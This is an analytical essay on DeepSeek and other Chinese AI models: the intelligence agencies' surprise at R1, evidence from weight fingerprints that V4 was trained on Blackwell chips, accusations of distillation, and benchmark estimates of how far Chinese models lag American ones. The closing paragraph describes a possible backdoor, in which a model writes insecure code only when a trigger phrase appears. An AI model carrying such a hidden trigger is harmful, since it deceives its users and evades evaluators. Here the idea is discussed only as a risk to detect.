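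People in the industry disagreed about how surprising R1 was. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Katrina Mulligan, who works on OpenAI's ties with military and intelligence officials, called it a "jarring moment" for her company, its competitors and the government. Elizabeth Economy, who interviewed Zegart for the Hoover podcast, remembered a meeting at which representatives of American AI companies were not surprised at all. Both accounts could be accurate, since a researcher could have known for a year that DeepSeek was good and still not have expected it to match o1 so soon. The Carnegie Endowment noted that DeepSeek had finished an initial version of R1 only a couple of months after o1, far faster than Chinese companies had caught up before.

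Some of the shock came from the fact that DeepSeek is Chinese. Google had released a reasoning model in December that was cheaper than R1 and did better on the few benchmarks Google reported, according to Patel and colleagues, but it didn't get the same attention.

### Failed collection, failed analysis or an unheard warning

The agencies' reporting on DeepSeek from before January 2025 remains classified, so outsiders have to infer what went wrong from what people have said since. The agencies could have failed to collect the relevant information, failed to analyze it, or sent a warning that nobody acted on.

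Most of the evidence that intelligence collection failed is general. Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, later admitted that the agencies had monitored technology too little, and the Special Competitive Studies Project had said that secret collection was lacking on many technological and economic subjects. DeepSeek would also have been a difficult target for human sources, because foreign recruiters would have had few chances to meet its researchers. Zegart's research assistant found information on 201 of the 223 people named on the company's five papers. More than half had never trained outside China, and most of the 49 who had spent time in the United States stayed only a year.

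Failed intelligence collection can't explain why the government missed what DeepSeek published. The V3 report described the model's design, performance and stated training compute, and anyone could download it for free.

Failed analysis explains these facts better. Jennifer Ewbank, a former CIA deputy director for digital innovation, told The Cipher Brief that many people in national security still saw China as a country that stole technology, even though real innovation was happening there. An analyst with that view could have read V3's report and dismissed it. Analysts also had trouble asking people who could have explained the report because, according to The Cipher Brief's opinion piece, officials treated an approach to an American company as "foreign intelligence collection", which required a burdensome review.

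The direct testimony that the agencies' analysis failed is weak, though. Usher said he would "hazard a guess" that the agencies had not seen DeepSeek's breakthrough coming. He was reasoning from the reactions of investors and policymakers, and said he had no access to current intelligence reports. Zegart said flatly that DeepSeek had surprised the CIA, but did not explain how she knew.

The best evidence that someone warned the government comes from OpenAI. Mulligan said that before releasing its first reasoning model, the company told senior officials, including some at the National Security Council and the Department of Energy, that it was four to six months ahead of its competitors. DeepSeek caught up about five months later, within that range, but OpenAI had not expected the first company to catch up to be Chinese, so officials had no particular reason to connect the forecast with DeepSeek.

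Of the three explanations, the least likely seems to be that the agencies gave a warning that went unheard. If they had predicted R1, they would have had a strong incentive to say so once commentators began blaming them. Instead, Ellis acknowledged weak coverage, even though a successful forecast would have helped him. Most probably, the agencies paid little attention to DeepSeek, and those who did notice it failed to understand what V3 meant or to tell senior officials.

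### The proposed reforms

The Cipher Brief's opinion piece proposed enlarging a small office under the director of national intelligence into a Techno-Economic Intelligence Center. The center would combine secret and public information on foreign technology, plan what to collect, and deal with companies on the agencies' behalf. Under the proposal, the CIA, the NSA and other agencies would also put more resources into foreign technology, especially China's, and analysts could talk to American companies more freely. The government would brief the public each year on how American and foreign technology compare.

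Most of these ideas came from the Special Competitive Studies Project's memo to the incoming president, and some sentences in the two documents are almost identical. The memo predates the fall in Nvidia's shares, so reformers already had their diagnosis when DeepSeek gave them a vivid example. The diagnosis may still be right, but the episode did much less to produce the reforms than the opinion piece suggests.

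The memo also went further on public information, calling for a National Open Source Center with at least 100 additional staff. It recommended that the President's Daily Brief, the classified summary that the agencies prepare for the president, include the best analysis from companies and think tanks.

Zegart's account of the Stanford meeting raises an objection to collecting more secrets. If computer scientists could follow DeepSeek by reading its papers, the government could have too. The objection is largely right about the January shock. A two-page summary of V3's report, noting what the $5.6 million excluded, would have prepared officials better than an intercepted message. Of the proposed reforms, the open source center would probably have helped most.

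Freer contact with companies might have helped less than reformers hoped, because its value depends on whom officials ask. They did talk to OpenAI, which was expecting an American rival. Stanford's faculty might have given them a better answer.

Secret collection could still have answered questions that DeepSeek's papers did not, such as how many chips it had and whether it had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. The second question has since become more important to the government. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA publicly warned of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" Chinese distillation of American models (Kelley, 2026, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*). But in January 2025 investors and officials were reacting mainly to R1's performance and V3's cost.

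Hindsight is also a problem. The Cipher Brief's piece accepts that DeepSeek may seem hard to pick out among China's many technology companies, but suggests that analysts could have started with Hangzhou, which offers AI developers up to 250 million yuan (about $34 million) a year in vouchers for computing power. That would have been a poor way to find DeepSeek, because it mostly ran its own data centers on High-Flyer's money. Testing every new Chinese open-weight model would have worked better, since V2 and V3 would have stood out without anyone having to guess which company mattered.

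That approach works only for developers that publish. DeepSeek is a poor example of a secret project because it posts its models online, yet the Modern War Institute cites it as evidence that countries will struggle to gauge a rival's progress toward superintelligence.

The agencies have adopted at least part of the reformers' program, judging by the growth the CIA has announced in its technology reporting. But the AI passage in the 2026 threat assessment contains nothing like the public comparison the reformers wanted. *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that the agencies had still not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology. They were complaining about the protection of American laboratories, which is a different job from understanding Chinese ones and competes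 for some of the same people and money.

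## DeepSeek V4 and official claims about how it was trained

In January 2025, DeepSeek's own papers had revealed more than officials seemed to know. But on February 23, 2026, an unnamed senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had used Nvidia's Blackwell chips, despite the export ban, to train a model it had not yet released. According to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026), the official said that the chips were probably in a DeepSeek data center in Inner Mongolia and that DeepSeek would remove technical signs of their use. The official also said the model had probably relied on distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, but declined to say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips.

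DeepSeek released a preview of the model, V4, on April 24. By December 2026 outsiders could check only some of the claims:

| Official's claim | Public evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek trained the model on Blackwells | Strong support from traces in V4's weights |
| The chips were probably in Inner Mongolia | Untested |
| DeepSeek would remove the signs | DeepSeek named no training chip, but the traces stayed in the weights |
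| The model drew on American models | American companies accuse DeepSeek of distillation, but the claim about V4 itself is untested |

### The smuggling report of December 2025

The Blackwell claim was already public. In December 2025, The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* cited six people with knowledge of the matter, who said DeepSeek was developing its next major model on several thousand Blackwells. They said buyers had first sent the chips to data centers in countries that could import them, then dismantled the servers and shipped the pieces to China. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training* adds that the data centers were in Southeast Asia, that Nvidia or its partners had installed and tested the machines there, and that the smugglers preferred eight-chip servers because they were easier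 to transport.

Nvidia told The Information that it had seen no evidence of such smuggling, which "seems far-fetched", according to China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026). But the smugglers reportedly took the servers apart only after inspection, so the company could easily have seen nothing wrong even if the story was true. Nvidia declined to comment on the official's statement in February.

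### What DeepSeek disclosed in April

DeepSeek released two versions of V4. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token, while the smaller V4-Flash uses 13 billion. The company's technical report, DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), puts V4-Pro's training data at 33 trillion tokens. The formula used earlier for V3 gives the approximate compute:

6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations

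That is about three times as much as V3 needed. DeepSeek disclosed the type of chip and the number of GPU hours used to train V3. The V4 report gives neither, though it details the batch sizes and learning rates. DeepSeek says it tested one technique on both Nvidia and Huawei chips. The technique made the model run 1.5 to 1.73 times faster on general inference, the work of answering users, but this doesn't show which chips DeepSeek used to train the model.

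Elsewhere in the report, in a passage about making training runs reproducible, DeepSeek describes its code in terms of "SMs" (streaming multiprocessors), Nvidia's name for the processor cores on its chips. DeepSeek therefore probably trained on Nvidia hardware, but the term doesn't show which chips, because the H800s it used for V3 also have SMs.

DeepSeek could have omitted the chip because it had broken export rules. It could also have wanted to avoid advertising its reliance on Nvidia when it was under pressure to help build a fully Chinese ecosystem (Shan and Patel, 2026, *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*). The omission fits the official's prediction but is weak evidence for it.

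### Traces of Blackwell in the weights

In November 2026, Unemployment Labs, a nonprofit led by former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, published much better evidence in *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. The analysis used only the models' published weights.

Before training starts, software fills the weights with pseudorandom numbers, which look random but can be reproduced by anyone who knows the starting value, called the seed. A chip divides this work among many parallel threads, and the number of threads affects where each number ends up. For a large model, Nvidia's older H100s and H800s use 270,336 threads, its Blackwell B200s and B300s use 303,104, and its GB200s and GB300s use 311,296. The same seed therefore produces a different arrangement of numbers on each group of chips.

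Training changes most of the weights, but a few keep their starting values almost exactly, such as those for words that never appeared in the training data. The rest keep a faint statistical relationship to their starting values. Unemployment Labs searched about 6 trillion combinations of seeds and chip layouts for the best match to these traces, then tested that match on weights it had left out of the search. V3 matched the older chips, V4-Flash matched the B200 or B300, and V4-Pro matched the GB200 or GB300.

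A search that large will produce some good matches by luck. Unemployment Labs calculated that the best lucky match would reach about 8 sigma. Sigma measures how far a result is from ordinary random variation. For each of the six Chinese models the company linked to Blackwell, the strongest result was at least 49 sigma. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

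AMD's MI300X chip could leave the same pattern if an operator switched on an unusual number of its cores. Nvidia and AMD chips do one of the calculations slightly differently. Owen (2026) reports in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* that of 377 values in V4-Flash where the two would differ, 363 matched Nvidia and none matched AMD. The test was inconclusive for V4-Pro. But the MI300X also needs an American license for export to China, so DeepSeek would have been using restricted hardware either way.

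The fingerprint only shows which chips created V4's starting weights, and a developer could in principle create them on one cluster and train on another. But DeepSeek would have had little reason to create the weights on its best chips and then do the long, expensive training on weaker ones. The simplest explanation is that it also trained V4 on Blackwells.

On that assumption, Unemployment Labs estimates that V4-Pro needed 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells for two to three months, with a wider range of 750 to 6,000. It estimates that V4-Flash needed 1,000 to 1,500. These rough figures are close to the "several thousand" in The Information's story.

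The location is harder to establish. Smuggled eight-chip servers could explain V4-Flash, because Nvidia's partners commonly sell B200s in servers of that size. They explain V4-Pro less well, because GB200s and GB300s usually come in racks of 72. Either the smugglers also moved some of these larger racks, or DeepSeek used some machines outside China. Using machines abroad would not necessarily have broken American rules at the time.

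Satellite images probably couldn't settle this, because a cluster of 4,000 Blackwells could fit inside an ordinary data center. At the power draw of Nvidia's 72-chip racks, it would need about 7 MW, or 4% of the power of Huawei's Horinger campus in the same region.

### How much of the work Huawei's chips did

V4 also had a well-publicized connection with Huawei. DeepSeek gave Chinese chipmakers early access to test V4's performance but did not offer it to American chipmakers, according to *DeepSeek Snubs Nvidia for Huawei*. At launch, DeepSeek said it had optimized V4 for Huawei's Ascend chips. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) recounts a later Reuters report that Ascends had done some of the training. That could mean post-training or pre-training, the much longer first stage in which a model learns from trillions of tokens.

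James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, reports that the team announced in June that it had post-trained the model on about 1,000 Ascend 910Cs. If the claim is accurate, Huawei's chips can refine a model of that size, but the team was further training a model that DeepSeek had already released.

More specific evidence came from a leaked transcript that soon circulated online after DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, answered prospective investors' questions for about four hours in July 2026. In it, Liang reportedly said that DeepSeek had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to about 4,000 Nvidia B-series chips. Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek then paused its next fundraising round and that Liang was frustrated that the discussion had become public. This suggests that the meeting was real, but the transcript may still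 contain errors. Liang also had an interest in persuading investors that DeepSeek had enough computing power.

Cunningham compared the chips' specifications and found the four-to-one ratio reasonable for answering users' requests, which depends heavily on how fast a chip can read its memory. Training depends more on raw calculation and constant communication between chips, and he estimates that one Nvidia GB300 does the work of eight to ten Ascends in training.

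At that ratio, 16,000 Ascends would be equivalent to 1,600 to 2,000 GB300s, enough to train V4-Pro in roughly two to five months if they did nothing else. Raw capacity therefore doesn't rule out training on Huawei chips. But Liang's remarks referred to the Ascend 950 series, which Huawei began shipping in volume only in 2026, probably too late to train a model that DeepSeek released in April. DeepSeek also needed chips to serve its customers. Cunningham estimates that customers used 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day, and that the whole allocation could realistically process only 3.1 to 4.8 trillion a day running V4-Pro, or 11 to 17 trillion running mostly V4-Flash.

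He concludes that the Ascends could plausibly serve DeepSeek's customers and do much of its post-training, but that there is no evidence they pre-trained V4. *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) describes DeepSeek's next model as a chance to extend Huawei's role from inference to full training, which would be odd if Huawei's chips had already trained V4. Huawei's involvement therefore doesn't contradict the official's claim about Blackwells.

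### The distillation notice

The distillation claim had a longer public history. According to Just Security, Microsoft researchers saw people with alleged ties to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's developer interface in 2024. OpenAI itself accused DeepSeek of distillation in a February 2026 memo to the House select committee on China, according to Yusuf Mahmood's testimony that April. Fox News reported that Anthropic alleged DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic's total combines the three companies, so it doesn't show how many of the exchanges were DeepSeek's.

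Distillation is also an ordinary technique. Helen Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that Google uses it to make its cheaper Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models, and that academics often distill commercial models for research. The American companies object when competitors distill their models in breach of the terms of service, often through disguised accounts.

In a memo on April 23, the day before the V4 preview, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused mostly China-based actors of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). TechRadar reported that the State Department then sent a cable that mentioned DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax and asked diplomats to raise the issue with other governments.

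On September 8 the NSA, the FBI and CISA published a joint notice. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls it the government's most detailed public account of this distillation. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. They said these companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models over millions of interactions since at least late 2024, MeriTalk reported. They also listed the models each company targeted and explained how it disguised its requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

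Most of that detail could have come from the American companies' logs, because requests to Claude or GPT pass through systems that the developer or its cloud partners control. Anthropic and OpenAI had already accused three of the six companies. The agencies may have contributed more to identifying who was behind particular accounts, since a log can show a suspicious account without showing its real owner. According to Kelley, the agencies also judged that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. The American companies' logs could hardly show that, so that judgment must rest on intelligence or on inference from how China works, and the public can't tell which.

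The agencies' boldest claim was that distillation is the "critical core" of how these companies develop models. The logs support this much less strongly than they support the claim that the companies extracted data. Even 100 billion extracted tokens would be only 0.3% of the 33 trillion that DeepSeek used to pre-train V4-Pro. Post-training needs far less data, so a few billion well-chosen tokens could make a large difference there. But DeepSeek could not have obtained V4's new design for handling long documents by copying chatbot answers. The V4 report does describe a distillation step, but the "teachers" in it were specialist models that DeepSeek had trained itself.

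Neither DeepSeek nor Beijing has answered the accusations in much detail. DeepSeek did not respond to The Information in December or to Reuters in February. The Chinese embassy's February reply, as Reuters quoted it, criticized American export controls but did not address whether DeepSeek had Blackwells. In April the embassy called the White House's distillation claims "pure slander", according to PC Gamer, and said that China takes protecting intellectual property seriously. Blanket denials like these are weak evidence, because Beijing would probably issue them whether or not the claims were true.

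### Weighing a claim whose source is secret

The official spoke while Washington was arguing about whether to sell China the H200, Nvidia's second most advanced chip at the time. President Trump had approved the sales in December 2025, but shipments had stalled over the conditions of sale. A day after the official's remarks, an export enforcement official told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold China any H200s, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). John Moolenaar (2025), an opponent of the sales who chairs the House select committee on China, had already cited the smuggling story in a letter asking for the evidence behind the H200 decision.

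An official who wanted to stop the sales had a motive to make this claim, but the claim didn't suit the whole administration. It was an argument against a sale the president had approved and an admission that American controls had failed to keep Blackwells out of China. The motive is therefore a reason to treat the claim with caution, but not to dismiss it.

Readers also have to judge whether the official's statement was independent of The Information's story. Reuters presented the statement as the government confirming that DeepSeek had access to the chips, but officials can confirm a story because they read it or were among its sources. As an invented example, suppose a reader of the original story thought it 60% likely that DeepSeek was using Blackwells. If officials were five times as likely to make the statement if it was true as if it was false, the statement would raise the estimate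 to 88%. If the H200 dispute made them willing to speak on thinner evidence, so that they were only twice as likely, the estimate would rise to 75%. If the official was only repeating the newspaper's sources, it should stay at about 60%. The official's independence could therefore matter more than the motive.

The claim about the type of chip has since held up well. Citing intelligence, Kratsios similarly claimed in the summer of 2026 that Moonshot had gained access to advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand. Unemployment Labs later found Blackwell traces in Moonshot's newest models too. In all, it found them at four of the ten Chinese developers whose recent models it discusses. Two developers picked at random from those ten would have had only a 13% chance of both being among the four. This suggests that the accusations rested on real information, though some of it may have come from the press.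 Two correct claims about chips are much weaker evidence that officials are right about locations or distillation.

The prediction that DeepSeek would remove the signs deserved the least weight in February because it protected the main claim from being disproved. If V4 had come out with no trace of Blackwells, the official could have said that DeepSeek had removed the evidence. DeepSeek did leave a trace, probably because it didn't know the trace was there.

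The best evidence on V4's chips was in the weights that DeepSeek posted in April, but Unemployment Labs didn't publish its analysis until November. During those months, the government could have tested the weights and published the result without exposing a secret source. Testing them could not have supported the claim that the chips were in Inner Mongolia, because the weights contain no record of where the chips were. The public still has only the official's word that they were "likely" there.

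## Measuring how far Chinese models trail American ones

DeepSeek published V4's weights, so anyone could run the model and measure its capabilities. DeepSeek's own results put V4 about two months behind the best American models, but CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing center, put it about eight months behind.

A Chinese model's lag is the number of months since the best American models were only as good as it is now. Testers have to decide what "as good" means, and their choices can change the estimate by several months.

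### How Epoch combines 41 benchmarks

Once the leading models all score near 100% on a benchmark, it can no longer distinguish them, and older models score near zero on the harder test that replaces it. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses this by combining many benchmarks, 41 according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch runs some of the tests itself and takes other scores from official leaderboards. A model doesn't need a score on every test. If one model has taken tests A and B and another has taken B and C, their results on B link A and C. The method, item response theory, comes from education, where examiners needed to compare students who had sat different exams.

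Epoch AI estimates a capability C for each model, and a difficulty D and a slope α for each benchmark. Together they give an expected score:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. A model with an ECI of 150 is 4.6 points above that difficulty, so α(C − D) is 0.21 × 4.6, or about 0.97, which gives an expected score of 72%. WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark, has the same difficulty but a slope of 0.08, so the same model should score 59%. A model has to gain about 13 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 on WeirdML. ARC-AGI therefore separates similar models better but saturates sooner.

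Software then finds the values that best fit all the known scores at once, without using release dates, countries or compute. Epoch AI leaves out any model with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch found that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so a gap in points can be roughly converted into time.

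Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that a single number oversimplifies capability. The scores are also noisy. In Epoch's October 2025 data, GPT-5 scored 150.0 at its medium reasoning setting and 148.5 at high, even though it reasons for longer at high. At 14 points a year, that difference equals more than a month of progress. Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, paid for the paper behind the method, but Epoch owns the index and publishes its code.

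### Reading off the lag

Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, on April 20, 2026, and Epoch AI gave it an ECI of 151.6. GPT-5, from August 2025, had 150, and Gemini 3 Pro reached 153.5 on November 18, 2025, so American developers had passed K2.6's level about five months before Moonshot reached it. The lag grows every day until a better open model appears. If none had appeared by May 28, the lag would have been more than six months.

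But 151.6 is only an estimate, with a 90% interval from 148.4 to 159.3. Epoch allows for this by refitting the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark scores. It counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the older closed model in at least 5% of the refits. Suppose K2.6 passed that test against GPT-5.2 Pro, which OpenAI released in December 2025 and which scored 2.6 points higher. The lag on K2.6's release day would then be counted from February 5, when the next better models came out, and would shrink from five months to about two and a half.

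In October 2025, Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed the best models by 3.5 months on average since 2023, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average gap was 7 points. Its newest general estimate, for January to May 2026, is a lag of four months and a gap of 8 points. The lag would be six months if Epoch required an open model to have the higher score.

Chinese models seem to trail American ones by closer to six months than four. At 14 points a year, developers need about seven months to gain 8 points. Epoch also compares the 8-point gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

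These figures cover open-weight models from any country. Until late 2024 the best open model was sometimes American, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model for a time, which shortened the average gap. Epoch AI found that Chinese models alone had trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. The distinction between open models and Chinese models matters less now that the strongest open models are Chinese.

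Epoch AI has also measured narrower skills more recently. Its *Open-weight models* lists a September 2026 test of reasoning about photos of IKEA furniture assembly, on which open models were about seven months behind. The following month, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported that the strongest open model at hacking tasks was GLM-5.3, developed by Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly known as Zhipu.

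### Four lags for one model

Z.ai released GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, on June 16, 2026, and several testers compared it with American models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covered its overall ability, and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested its hacking skills. In *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), yaroslavvb looked for the earliest closed model that had scored at least as high as GLM-5.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which averages scores on hard benchmarks.

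| Judge | What GLM-5.2 matched | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, on coding | Between Claude Opus 4.7 (April 2026) and Opus 4.8 | Two months or less |
| yaroslavvb, from Artificial Analysis scores | GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 3.4 months |
| UK AISI, on hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on short tasks, Opus 4.5 (November 2025) on long ones | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | About 6 months |

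The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement. CAISI's tests include PortBench, a software benchmark that CAISI wrote and has never published, so developers could not have trained on its questions. Epoch says that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, and that its own estimate of the lag may therefore be too short.

The two figures also cover different times. The Artificial Analysis figure is for the day GLM-5.2 came out, when the lag was shortest, whereas Epoch averages the lag over every day in its period. Averaging scores may also distort the result. A June 2026 forum post, *How far do open weights trail the frontier*, plotted the lag using ECI scores and found a different pattern from a similar chart based on Artificial Analysis, in which the lag shrank sharply for the latest models. The post suggests that this may be because the Artificial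 Analysis index has no equivalent of Epoch's S-shaped curve.

A lag in months is also a poor measure of the size of the lead. On the Artificial Analysis index, GLM-5.2 scored 51 and the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The difference can be much larger when American models have just improved sharply, as UK AISI says they did at hacking in April 2026. In July, UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on Moonshot's newest model. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026).

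CAISI has an institutional interest in finding a large American lead. It belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American AI, and when its parent agency, NIST, announced an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it showed that "American AI dominates". Outsiders also can't check the PortBench results. But CAISI chose its benchmarks for V4 before it saw the results, and two months later it estimated a shorter lag for GLM-5.2, so it doesn't seem to be exaggerating the lead.

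### DeepSeek V4 Pro against GPT-5.5

CAISI's comparison of DeepSeek's V4 Pro with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 shows how a set of scores is converted into an estimate of lag. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23, 2026, a day before DeepSeek's V4 preview. Both companies have since released newer models, but CAISI's full table makes this pair the easiest to work through.

| Benchmark | Subject | V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
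|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 32% | 71% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 44% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract puzzles | 46% | 79% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing bugs in real software | 74% | 81% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 90% | 96% |
| FrontierScience | Olympiad and research science | 74% | 79% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | School competition mathematics | 97% | 100% |
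| SMT 2025 | School competition mathematics | 96% | 99% |
| PUMaC 2024 | School competition mathematics | 96% | 96% |

GPT-5.5 leads by an average of 35 points on the first three benchmarks and 4 on the other six. A tester who ran only those six would conclude that the models were nearly equal.

CAISI combines the results with a simpler version of Epoch's method. It fits a difficulty to each task instead of each benchmark, and gives equal weight to five subjects: hacking, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. V4 Pro came out at 800 and GPT-5.5 at 1,260, each with a margin of 28. On this scale, 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten, so a lead of 460 multiplies them by about 14:

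10^(460 ÷ 400) ≈ 14

GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, and about 61% of the time on one that V4 Pro solves 10% of the time. On a task that V4 Pro solves 95% of the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed more than 99% of the time, and a short test could easily fail to show the difference.

To convert this into months, CAISI looked for an earlier American model at about the same level as V4 Pro. Claude Opus 4.6, released on February 5, scored 999, well above V4 Pro. GPT-5 was at about the same level, and OpenAI released it on August 7, 2025, eight and a half months before V4. CAISI calls the lag "about 8 months".

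DeepSeek's two-month figure comes from comparing V4 with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on benchmarks that DeepSeek selected for its report. A developer has a reason to report tests on which its model does well. V4's three weakest results in CAISI's table were all on benchmarks missing from DeepSeek's report.

### Why a good score can mislead

Training data can contain a benchmark's questions, so a model may be reproducing memorized answers instead of solving the problems. Epoch AI warns about this particularly for MATH Level 5, an older set of math problems, because developers train many models on similar material. Developers can also target a benchmark without having its questions by training on many problems of the same type.

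GLM-5.2's results fit one or both explanations. CAISI scored it at 75% on SWE-bench Verified, which is public, against 79% for Opus 4.6, and at 42% on PortBench, which is private, against 60% for Opus. But the benchmarks also test different skills. PortBench involves rewriting a whole program, which is a longer job than fixing one bug, and that could account for some of the difference. Leaks can't fully explain V4 Pro's results, because its largest deficit was on hacking challenges that are public.

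The tester's setup also affects scores. CAISI used a special prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics benchmarks, and GLM-5.2's scores were 5–10% lower without it. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA-Diamond for its October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Epoch measured an average of 55% over 16 runs and could not identify the exact cause of the difference. Yi-34B-Chat, an older Chinese model, scored 15% on the same multiple-choice test, less than the 25% expected from guessing, because it often didn't give its answers in the required format. A tester who knows one company's models better than another's could accidentally widen the measured gap between them. CAISI tries to avoid this by using the settings that developers recommend and checking that it can reproduce some of their published scores.

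Benchmarks can hide differences between models that score near the maximum. On CAISI's three mathematics benchmarks, GLM-5.2 scored between 95% and 99% and GPT-5.5 between 96% and 100%. The models may be equally good at mathematics, or school competition problems may now be too easy to show which is better.

Even an index that handles these problems well combines many skills into one number, so two models with the same score can differ a lot in practice. In the results CAISI published with its GLM-5.2 assessment, for example, GPT-5.5 beat Anthropic's Mythos Preview on hacking challenges, 71% to 66%, but lost on ExploitBench, 41% to 57%. ExploitBench measures how far a model can get in turning a known software flaw into a working attack.

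A Chinese model with the same ECI as an American one may therefore be worse at some of the things people use these models for. If Chinese developers aim their training at public benchmarks more than American developers do, the real gap is probably larger than the gap in ECI.

### Why Chinese models are easy to study

CAISI downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro and ran the models on cloud servers it controlled. It didn't have to send its questions to the Chinese developers, who could have recorded them or used them to prepare their next models. The developers also couldn't swap in a stronger version for the test. Anyone who keeps a copy of the weights can repeat the test in five years, even if the developers withdraw the models.

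American models are harder for outsiders to examine because most are available only through their developers' services. Safety filters on those services block some requests, so CAISI measured the full capabilities of GPT-5.5 and Claude on versions with the system-level filters switched off, which ordinary customers can't get. Open weights also let researchers look inside a model, which is how Unemployment Labs found traces of Blackwell chips in V4.

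Running a model independently may produce different results from what the developer's customers get. CAISI served GLM-5.2 in a compressed format because Z.ai appears to use the same one, but warned that tests through Z.ai's own service might come out differently, especially on safety.

Some Chinese models are not open. Epoch lists Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through a paid interface, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16 but planned to publish its weights within eleven days. If Chinese companies start keeping their best models closed, public testers will lose much of this advantage.

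### What no public test can reach

Public tests cover only the models that developers release. An American official described DeepSeek's V4 two months before its release, so the government knew about at least one Chinese model before the public could test it. If a Chinese company keeps a stronger model for its own staff, the true lag would be shorter than the published one, while the unreleased models at American laboratories would make it longer.

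Release dates are an imperfect guide because companies may wait different lengths of time before releasing a finished model, and nobody outside the companies knows how long. Suppose an American company finishes a model and spends three months on safety tests before releasing it. Six months after that release, a Chinese company releases an equally good model that it finished one month earlier. The releases are six months apart, but the Chinese company finished its model eight months after the American one.

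Public tests also miss military versions. The Chinese armed forces could train an open-weight model further on secret data without disclosing what it can do, and tests of the public version would show roughly the capabilities they started from. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report on Chinese models with an annex on the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force and Zhipu, the developer of GLM-5.2. The report also has a classified annex, so the lawmakers evidently had secret material on at least some of the subject.

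The report also warns that Chinese models may behave in ways that ordinary evaluations don't detect. A developer could, for example, train a model to write insecure code only when a particular phrase appears in the request. Having the weights helps less with finding such behavior than with measuring ability, because a tester who doesn't know the phrase has to search an enormous number of possible inputs. The report attributes much of China's apparent progress to capabilities taken from American models, which could help explain why the measured gap is so narrow.

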